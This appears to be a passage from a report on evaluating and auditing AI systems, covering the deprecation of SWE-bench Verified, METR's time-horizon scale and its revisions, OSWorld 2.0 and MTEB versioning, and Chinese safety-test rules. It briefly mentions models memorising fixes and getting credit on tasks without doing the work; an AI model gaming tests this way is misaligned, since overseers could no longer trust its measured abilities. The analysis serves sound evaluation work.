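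Even organisations that kept Verified did not all run the same test. Epoch AI uses 484 of the tasks because the others do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 before moving to all 500. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its harness, and scores improved significantly. It numbered the new version 2.0.0, retested important models, and now shows only results from that version onwards by default. An auditor who relies on an Epoch AI score should cite the version number.

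### A procedure for deprecating a benchmark

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, had proposed a procedure for such cases seven months before OpenAI's notice. They list seven reasons to deprecate a test:

1. saturation;
2. contamination;
3. statistical bias, as when a model can score well by always giving the most common answer;
4. a high rate of errors in the questions or answers;
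5. an obsolete task, which people no longer care about or have effectively solved;
6. invalidated assumptions, such as assuming that finding one fact in a long text represents real document searches;
7. semantic drift, when the meaning of a task or label changes over time.

The list is open-ended and has no thresholds. San Joaquin and colleagues compare it to case law, in which past decisions guide later ones. Contamination and errors clearly apply to Verified. METR's results also cast doubt on the assumption that a solution that passes the tests is good enough to use.

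Full deprecation means that people should stop using the test on current and future models. Partial deprecation means updating it, for instance by removing leaked items or correcting wrong answers. Both have three stages. First, the test's developers or an outside body decide which parts remain valid. They then publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. Finally, they notify users, preferably through the channels where the test first appeared.

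Government agencies, industry groups and other outsiders could also deprecate a test, which matters when its developers have run out of money or refuse to act. Because outsiders may have their own motives, San Joaquin and colleagues want them to offer appeals with a named contact and a deadline for a decision. On appeal, a developer could propose partial rather than full deprecation. The researchers also recommend a review board of independent experts.

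For the EU, they propose that the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, keep lists of deprecated tests for dangerous capabilities. The Office would notify national authorities, and companies that sell models in the EU would have to update their published reports by a deadline. OpenAI used Verified in its safety framework, so the benchmark might have qualified for such a list. An official list would also have given auditors a decision from the Office rather than from a competitor.

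Measured against this procedure, OpenAI's notice has strong evidence but little guidance for people who were already relying on the test.

| What the procedure calls for | What OpenAI's notice contains |
|---|---|
| Reasons and evidence | Audit figures, examples of faulty tests and memorised fixes from three models |
| Which parts remain valid | A few named tasks as examples, but no division of the 500 into sound and faulty |
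| Timetable | None; OpenAI had already stopped reporting scores |
| Alternatives | SWE-bench Pro, until OpenAI retracted the recommendation less than five months later |
| Advice on old results | A warning that recent gains no longer reflect real improvement, with no cut-off date or correction |
| Contact and appeals | None |

For an auditor, the most serious gap in the notice is the lack of advice on old results. A company that had used a Verified score to show compliance in 2025 could not tell from the notice whether that evidence was still valid. Recommending an alternative is risky even under the full procedure. San Joaquin and colleagues include a fictional deprecation report for the original SWE-bench that recommends Verified, since withdrawn, as the replacement.

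OpenAI could have proposed removing only the 82 faulty tasks and keeping the other 418. If GPT-5.2 solved 400 of the original 500 tasks, which matches its reported score of 80%, and the only faulty tasks among them were the 31 near-impossible ones, it would have solved 369 of the remaining 418, or 88%. The repaired test would be fairer but closer to saturation, and its answers would still be public.

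A partial repair of this kind can preserve old results. Suppose a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge with 2,500 questions, keeps 1,000 of them and their answers unchanged. A score on the 1,000 is not comparable with one on all 2,500, but anyone who kept an older model's individual answers can calculate its score on the smaller set without running the model again.

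## How METR replaced its tasks while keeping the time-horizon scale

METR measures how well AI models work autonomously in terms of the time a skilled person needs to do the same work. Because this unit isn't tied to a particular set of tasks, METR can replace tasks and still report results in minutes and hours. A score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, has no equivalent on SWE-bench Pro, because each percentage refers only to its own tasks. When METR replaced tasks in January 2026, some models' results moved by more than half, even though the models had not changed.

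### Human time as a unit

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

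To set the human times, METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) If it has no usable times for a task, it relies mostly on expert estimates. Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and the harness marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

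p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should pass 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, equal to h × (1/4)^(1/β). In this example it is 30 minutes, but with a β of 0.5 it would be seven and a half minutes.

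Because one axis of the curve is human time, METR can place a new task on that axis by timing people, before any AI has tried the task. This keeps the scale consistent only if new two-hour tasks are about as hard for AI, on average, as the old ones, and if METR times people in the same way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, include the first condition in their definition of a horizon, which always refers to tasks drawn from a particular distribution. Suppose a model solves half of all two-hour debugging tasks but only 30% of two-hour tasks in experimental design. Replacing some of the debugging tasks with design tasks would shorten the model's horizon, even though both kinds take people two hours.

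### What version 1.1 changed

Version 1.0 had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR removed 15 and added 73, for a total of 228. It also revised 53 tasks, changing only the definition of 27, only the human time of 13, and both in the other 13. The remaining 102 original tasks were unchanged and make up fewer than half of the new suite. METR generally removed or revised tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring code had errors, or a model could easily get credit without doing the work. The new tasks all came from HCAST, METR's existing collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original study.

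The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made time-horizon estimates for the strongest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated time horizon. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks, compared with six of the 14 before, so the upper end of the scale depends mostly on estimated human times.

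METR also changed its harness from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models that had version 1.0 results. It left out the others because they were no longer publicly available, needed major changes to the software that connects them to tools, or had been far behind the leading models when they were released.

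GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and o3's rose by 29%. The estimates for three Claude models rose by between 7% and 18%. Those for two versions of GPT-4 fell, one by 35% and the other by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but this is weak reassurance because the intervals were wide, with GPT-5's running from 68 to 281 minutes.

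The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises yearly growth in the time horizon from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in that calculation.

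A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, called the faster pace "the most relevant news from the update". The estimate changed because METR measured much the same history with different tasks, not because AI progress had sped up between the two versions, though the new estimate may well be more accurate.

### Separating the effects of tasks, harness and models

METR ran three models on both sets of tasks in both harnesses. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

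| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The harness made almost no difference on the new tasks, so METR attributes most of the change between versions to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the harness.

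For an individual model, it is less certain how much of the change came from the tasks and how much from the harness. o3's horizon rose from 94 minutes to 119. If METR had changed the tasks first, they would have raised the horizon by 23%, and the harness would then have raised it by 3%. If METR had changed the harness first, it would have lowered the horizon by 17%, and the tasks would then have raised it by 53%. There is therefore no single correct figure for the effect of the tasks. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the 73 added tasks from the effects of removing and repairing others.

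The effect of chance is just as hard to isolate. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes when METR switched to Inspect, but its task scores did not differ significantly between the two harnesses. The increase of about a third may therefore be mostly noise. METR's confidence intervals can't be used to tell, because they also include uncertainty about which tasks the suite happened to contain.

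The choice of models also affects the doubling time, and METR did not use exactly the same models for both trends. A crude check is to compare two models that have estimates in both versions. Between the March 2023 GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled 5.7 times in version 1.0 and 6.5 times in version 1.1, which is about 13% faster growth. The full trends differ by 26%. The rest of that difference depends on the models in between, including those METR left out, and finding how much of it comes from model selection would require fitting both trends to the same models.

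METR thinks the new tasks in version 1.1 probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Version 1.1 kept the same unit, and METR considers the better suite worth a slight change in "the quantity being estimated".

### A correction without a new test run

On 3 March 2026 METR lowered its 50% horizons for recent models by up to 20% without rerunning any of them. Its fitting software had penalised large values of β (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon was overstated. The correction reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to 12. METR recorded the change in a public change log but kept the version number, so accurate citations of version 1.1 made a few weeks apart could give different horizons for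 the same model.

Later that month METR published a note on how much other modelling choices matter. In one test, METR replaced Opus 4.6's occasional failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. Without those failures, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% sooner. An auditor should be wary of a pass mark based on a measure that can fall when the system does better, though the 80% horizon rose as expected, almost doubling.

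The note also reports the effects of leaving out the public tasks and allowing for errors in the human times. All the results below come from the same runs of Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Original, February 2026 | About 14 h 30 min |
| Corrected, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
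| Corrected, private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment is speculative. METR estimates that 80% of its guesses at task length are within a factor of four of the true value, and its guesses for the longest tasks are the most likely to be too high. To estimate the effect of these errors, it added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

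About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them barely affects most models' 50% horizons. Opus 4.6 was an exception because it did very well on RE-Bench, five public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect an estimate. It also thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any modelling choice.

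### When few tasks are longer than the horizon

To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs many tasks shorter than that length and many longer. Version 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software-engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. The 95% confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve rather than on observed failures at that length.

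In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Estimates in that range are best read as lower bounds, because they are poor evidence that a model can't do much longer tasks. This is a problem for safety audits, which usually have to show that a model is below a dangerous level. The estimate for Opus 4.6 had an upper limit of 66 hours, so an auditor could not have concluded that the model was below a 40-hour threshold.

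Longer tasks may not solve the problem indefinitely. Cotra doubts that the time-horizon concept works for projects of many weeks, because people can usually divide them into shorter pieces. If an AI agent could do the same, it might complete a year-long project once it could reliably handle 80-hour tasks. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take. This might indicate difficulty better, but METR would have to re-time the old tasks in the new unit before it could compare results.

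### The harder tasks of November 2026

METR extended the scale again on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models on skills relevant to AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

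METR still measures horizons in human time. But version 1.1 stops being reliable at 16 hours, so it cannot confirm longer horizons measured with the new tasks. METR can check the two suites against each other only with models whose horizons both can measure, as it did in January with models such as o3. Without that check, a rise from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a longer horizon on the new tasks could reflect better models, different tasks or both.

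A difference in doubling times also shows a change of pace only if the trends cover the same period and similar models. If a new suite gave a doubling time of 110 days, that would look faster than version 1.1's 131 days since 2023 but slower than its 89 days since 2024. These figures are easy to mix up. Newsroom America gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot, but the original figure was seven months, and four is close to version 1.1's post-2023 figure.

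METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An auditor who cites a time horizon should therefore say whether it applies only to work that a computer can check.

### Criticisms of the scale

Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps in human time are equal steps in difficulty for AI. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a curve that could bend, and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may also explain why the GPT-4 estimates fell so far in version 1.1, because where difficulty barely changes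 with human time, a small difference in success changes the estimated horizon a lot. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. METR accepts in its March note that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for a model.

*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and suggests that test data may show only which model is better, not how many times better. That would undermine claims about the speed of progress more than it would undermine a threshold, which only requires placing a model above or below one point, as long as that point stays fixed when the tasks change.

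The human times are another weakness. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis handled uncertainty in the human times. However, a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, while METR's adjustment for noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, but a threshold depends on single horizons.

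The most common objection is that real work is harder than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's scale at 80% success are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derives the METR side of this comparison from scores on another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but METR agrees with the general point. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and that its human completion times better reflect a new hire or contractor than someone who already knows the project. It also expects horizons to differ between fields by several orders of magnitude.

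METR rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* finds a similar idea behind many posts that share the chart: that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR's objection is fair, but it means that a safety threshold set in hours needs separate evidence about what a model with that horizon could do outside the test.

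### Thresholds without a version number

Suppose a developer promises stronger security for any model with a time horizon of at least three hours. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 18 minutes in version 1.0 and 3 hours 34 minutes in version 1.1, so whether the promise applied would depend on which version was used. Someone who looked up the figure might have missed the conflict, because in August 2026 METR's FAQ still gave GPT-5's horizon as about 2 hours 17 minutes, on a page whose current version was 1.1.

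Specifying the version number in a threshold would not be enough. Under version 1.1, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded a 13-hour limit in February but met it in March. The threshold should also specify the date of the analysis or the exact release of METR's code, whether the limit applies to the 50% or the 80% horizon, and whether the estimate or the upper end of its confidence interval must be below the limit. The upper end is the more cautious choice for a safety promise, though few capable models would pass near the top of a suite's range.

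Revisions also affect plans based on the trend. If a model has a horizon of five hours and the limit is 40 hours, the developer has three doublings to prepare. Three doublings take 495 days at version 1.0's post-2023 rate and 393 days at version 1.1's, so the developer has over three months less under version 1.1.

Tying a rule to one version of the suite permanently would fail sooner here than with most tests. Auditors can't check a 40-hour limit under version 1.1, because the suite can't measure time horizons that long. The rule therefore needs to specify what happens when METR replaces the suite. One option is to run a few models with time horizons near the old limit on both versions and use their results to reset the limit. The new limit might not be 40 hours, even though the unit is still hours.

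An auditor can do part of this work alone, because METR publishes its analysis code and its data on past runs. An auditor could have used these to reproduce the March correction. Testing a new model on the full suite requires METR's cooperation, because most of the tasks are private. METR does not promise to evaluate every important model, and in August 2026 its list of recent models without a time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A threshold that applies only once METR has published a figure would not have covered either model.

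## How OSWorld 2.0 and MTEB record everything that affects a score

When METR corrected its fitting software in March 2026, some models' time horizons fell by up to 20%, but the version number stayed the same. To prevent this kind of confusion, OSWorld 2.0, which tests AI agents on computer work, and MTEB, which tests the models behind many search tools, give each part of the test its own version. An auditor can use their records to identify the test behind a score, but a second auditor may still be unable to repeat the test because AI providers change and withdraw their models.

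### OSWorld's release manifests

The research group XLANG Lab released the original OSWorld in April 2024. It expected virtual machines to make results almost fully reproducible, and spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks. Users still reported about 300 faults, some caused by changes to web pages, and XLANG Lab published a major repair in July 2025. Epoch AI warns that the task instructions keep changing, which makes comparisons over time uncertain, and that about 10% of the tasks rely on live data. Eight tasks that use Google Drive may fail to set up, so the maintainers accept results on either all 369 tasks or only the other 361, according to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld*.

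*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes 108 tasks that are much longer than those in the original OSWorld. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's policy, finding receipts in an email account and matching them to bank records. A new email that changes the claim may arrive halfway through. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 websites for these tasks so that a redesign of a real site would not affect the test.

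Each release has a manifest that lists everything that makes up the release: the tags (version names) of the tasks, websites and code, hashes of the tasks, and the machine images from which every run starts. A hash, like the checksums in MLPerf's replication rules, changes if anything in the file changes. When XLANG Lab corrects something, it creates new tags and a new manifest and never edits the old one. A reader can therefore still find out exactly what a score from June meant after the maintainers correct the tasks in August.

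Tags alone would not be enough, because programmers can move or delete them. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (2026), a study of altered tags in the version-control system Git, recommends recording both the tag and the hash it pointed to at the time. The code-hosting site GitHub has let maintainers lock their releases since August 2025, but the setting is off by default.

Someone also has to check the hashes. In *EnvOS* (2026), another test of computer-use agents, the software recalculates the hash of every listed file before each attempt and stops if any file has changed. An auditor who checks only once, before a test that runs for several days, could miss a later change.

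Matching hashes show that two people used the same files, but the files may still be wrong. *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark* (2026) describes a manuscript that contained a corrected value while the public release kept the old one. The benchmark's accounting also marked some runs with empty output files as complete.

A maintainer can also publish the hash of a file of hidden prompts, so that an auditor who later inspects the file under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that nobody has changed it since.

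### Two scores from one release

An OSWorld 2.0 release number leaves several evaluation choices unspecified. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 on "v2026.08.08, offline set, partial score". According to the software company Vellum, Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 75.4%, also on the August release and with partial credit.

OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, with the official settings. Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading, according to Steel.dev. If the pass mark were 72%, Opus 5 would pass on Anthropic's figure and fail on OpenAI's, even if neither company had made a mistake. Under strict scoring, which gives no credit for unfinished tasks, Anthropic's figure falls to 39.6%.

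The agent's settings also affect scores. In XLANG Lab's own tests on the June release, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when limited to one action per step and 18.2% when allowed several.

Companies can also describe their own tests wrongly. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected a system card that had described a change to the grading of BenchCAD, a design test, when the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. This mistake is easy to make when people write up a test afterwards from their plans, so the harness should write the record while the test runs.

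### MTEB's four levels of versioning

MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, tests models that turn text into lists of numbers so that software can find passages with similar meanings. *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of versioning.

| Level | What has its own version | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The evaluation procedure, such as how it samples examples | Mistaking a new method for a better or worse model |
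| Dataset | The exact revision of the data | Unnoticed changes to a score after someone fixes labels or removes duplicates |
| Model | A particular set of weights or version of a hosted model | Giving an old score to an updated model |
| Code | The MTEB software package | Differences caused by changes to the software |

The levels are useful because these parts change at different times. If the maintainers remove duplicate questions from one dataset, only scores that use that dataset need a new label. Until 2024, HELM lacked this protection for many of its datasets because it downloaded whatever revision was current.

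Versioning has worked least well at the code level. MTEB uses semantic versioning, under which an update that breaks compatibility should change the first part of the version number. During a large expansion into more languages, the maintainers sometimes released breaking changes under minor version numbers, and users complained. Chung and colleagues say they now emphasize compatibility more, but an auditor should still cite the full package version.

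Exact versions were not enough to reproduce every result. MTEB used to display scores that developers reported themselves, and its maintainers had trouble reproducing some of them when they moved to a central collection of verified results. Some models need "query:" before a search and "passage:" before a document, and others need different instructions for each kind of task. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until MTEB added support for such prefixes. MTEB now requires each model to have a reference implementation that shows how to call it.

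The MTEB leaderboard shows what share of a benchmark's datasets a model has *not* trained on. If a benchmark has 40 datasets and a developer used training data from two of them, the model's "zero-shot score" is 1 − 2/40, or 95%. At first, the leaderboard hid every model below 100% but showed models whose training data was unknown. This penalized developers who disclosed their training data, and the maintainers changed it after complaints. An audit record should distinguish a model with no known exposure to the test datasets from one whose developer did not say what it was trained on.

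### How much the pipeline can change a score

A September 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, provides the best evidence of what happens when these details go unrecorded. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open-weight models and four specialised in cybersecurity.

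For each benchmark, the researchers compared the documentation with the released code. They then ran the models through the original pipeline and through their own harness, which standardised nine settings, such as the prompt template, the output limit and the treatment of invalid answers. The questions and correct answers stayed the same.

Some of the original scores were badly wrong. One benchmark limited output to five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The harness searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

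On another test, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, and the benchmark excluded unreadable answers from the score, so the result was 100%. Counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%, while the standardised pipeline gives 70.9%. A record should include the number of unreadable answers, because an auditor who saw only the 100% would have no reason to suspect a problem.

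Under the standardised pipeline, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47 on a 100-question computer-security test, so the order partly reversed, and between 0.03 and 0.73 on the other benchmarks.

When two rules for extracting answers disagreed, the median effect on a model's score was 1.3 percentage points, but the largest was 79.7. The standardised scores are not necessarily the true ones either, because Berriche and colleagues had to choose how to handle partial credit and used an AI model to extract answers. They describe their harness as a diagnostic tool. More worrying for auditors, documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 settings they examined. In one case, the paper specified random sampling but the released script always chose the most likely word,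 which made a 40-point difference to one model's score.

### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The harness can affect a score just as much when both versions work as intended. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that an AI agent has to work out without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

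| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference with the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. An auditor who tested only one harness would misjudge how much the effort setting matters in general.

The pattern continued with the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it was the first to reach 100%. That run used the adapted setup. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol,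 went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when OpenAI turned on the same two features.

ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. For an audit, the better choice is usually the one closest to what customers will use. If a company's product discards the model's reasoning after each request, the 99.9% is weak evidence of how that product will perform. The adapter also belongs partly to the harness and partly to the system under test, so an auditor has to describe it in the record of both.

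Readers could easily miss this in OpenAI's launch table for Astra, which lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as other models' scores. OpenAI says in a footnote that it ran Astra with its own harness, but doesn't say which harness was used for the other models.

### What published records leave out

Most published results come with far less detail. In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and checked whether each came with basic settings: the temperature, the output limit and, for agents, the evaluation plan and limits on the run. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one. Even a test with all these settings reported may not be repeatable, because the check did not cover random seeds or hardware.

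For 180 combinations of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied 16.6% on average. Part of this difference may come from how the results were collected, since many came from harness logs, which record settings automatically.

Only 1.8% of the combinations had results from more than one source. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which different organisations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them (51.9%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. Some of the disagreements on small tests may be chance, because the threshold ignores sampling error. The sample is also too small and unusual to show that half of all published scores are unreliable, but it does show that an auditor shouldn't assume two organisations will get the same score on a benchmark of the same name.

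The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, numbered AI 800-2. Reuel and colleagues cite it as an initial public draft from January 2026, but their reference gives it the title of a different NIST document, on managing misuse risk, so an auditor who uses the guidance should keep a copy. The auditor should also name the draft and check on the day of signing whether a later version has replaced it.

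### What version records cannot fix

Even when a manifest keeps the test the same, a model that runs on someone else's computers can change. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that MTEB relies on providers to keep serving the same model under the same name. Berriche and colleagues recommend recording the exact model ID and the time of each run, which narrows down when a change could have happened but doesn't show whether one did.

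If a provider withdraws a hosted model, nobody else can repeat the test. This is why METR could not re-estimate some models for version 1.1. The client's contract could require the provider to keep the tested model version available until the next audit.

The models used to run a benchmark can become unavailable, just like the model being tested. In XLANG Lab's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded some of the work and answered as the user when an agent asked a question. Most of the partial score came from automated checks of files and settings, and only 11.53% came from the AI judge. Losing the judge could affect the strict score more, because a single failed check can turn a completed task into a failure.

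The output of hosted models also varies from run to run. A server often processes many customers' requests together, and the grouping can slightly change how its chips round numbers. If two possible next words are almost equally likely, the rounding can change which one the model picks, even at a temperature of zero. For an agent that takes hundreds of steps, one different word can lead to a different result.

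An unchanged agent can score differently each time it takes the test. Suppose an agent always completes 15 of 108 tasks, completes each of another 20 half the time and always fails the rest. It will average 25 completed tasks, or 23%. Two auditors who each run the test once will get results within about six percentage points of each other 95% of the time. If the first gets 23% and the second gets 19%, the difference does not show that the agent has changed.

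Live websites are harder to deal with because a page can change between two runs and nobody can restore the old version. XLANG Lab avoids much of this problem by using copies of websites, but some tasks still need the internet. The offline set leaves those tasks out, so it is easier to repeat but covers less of what people do with computers.

### A minimum record

The table shows the records an auditor could keep when testing an invented office agent on OSWorld 2.0. The release and the judge are real, and the other details are made up.

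| Part | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Mean partial score of at least 60% over three runs |
| Release | v2026.06.24, all 108 tasks; copy and hash of the manifest; no changes to tasks or grading |
| System under test | Exact model ID, reasoning effort and output limit; copies of the system prompt, filters and tool definitions |
| Harness | Hash of the code; 500 steps; one action per step; reasoning kept between requests; retries only after a server error |
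| Judge and simulated user | Exact ID of Claude Sonnet 4.6; copies of its instructions; temperature |
| Environment | Machine images and type, cloud region, internet access, start and end time of every run |
| Scoring rules | Every task has equal weight; a crash or an unreadable answer counts as zero |
| Results | 63.1%, 61.8% and 64.0%, mean 63.0%; score for every task; four crashes |
| Stored evidence | All outputs, screenshots and final machine states; hash of the archive; who may see it |
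| Exposure | Developer reports no training on these tasks; auditor could not check |
| Corrections | Date, reason and effect of any later change to this record |

A second auditor should first check the hashes and then regrade the stored results, using the original judge for the AI-graded part. If that gives 63.0%, the original score followed from the evidence and the stated rules.

The second auditor then runs the agent again. If the new runs average 55%, well outside the spread of the original three, the agent, a website or one of the hosted models has probably changed, since the auditor has already checked the scoring rules and ruled them out. As with HELM, rerunning an open-weight model that the first auditor also tested would help identify which one changed.

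## How Chinese and EU rules refer to tests that must change

Two parties to a contract can name an exact release of a test and agree on another when the first is no longer useful. Legislators and regulators take much longer to change a rule. They can use a static reference, which adopts one dated version of a document, or a dynamic reference, which adopts whichever version is current. The 2024 version of Chinese requirements for generative AI uses a static reference to the 2022 edition of a glossary of security terms. Its 2025 successor uses a dynamic reference, citing the glossary without a date so that the latest edition applies.

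Neither static nor dynamic references suit AI tests well. A static reference to SWE-bench Verified would have tied a rule to a test that, within two years, OpenAI called unfit for leading models. A dynamic reference would let a private maintainer raise or lower a legal requirement by publishing a new release. China and the EU avoid the problem by not naming a suite. China describes how to build a test, and the EU asks for "state-of-the-art" testing.

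### China's question banks

The first Chinese text is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, it sets the standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) turned it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* lists it as recommended, so it is not mandatory in itself.

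Under both texts, a company that offers a chatbot or image generator to the public builds its own banks of test questions.

| Test | Size of the bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | At least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | At least 1,000 for each check | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 on 17 of the risks | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
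| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 on subjects such as China's political system, history, gender and health | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The 31 risks range from incitement to subvert state power to leaked trade secrets and grossly inaccurate medical information. The bank should have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums total 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. The 2025 standard also calls for questions in every language and for every type of output the service supports. The company should update its banks at least once a month.

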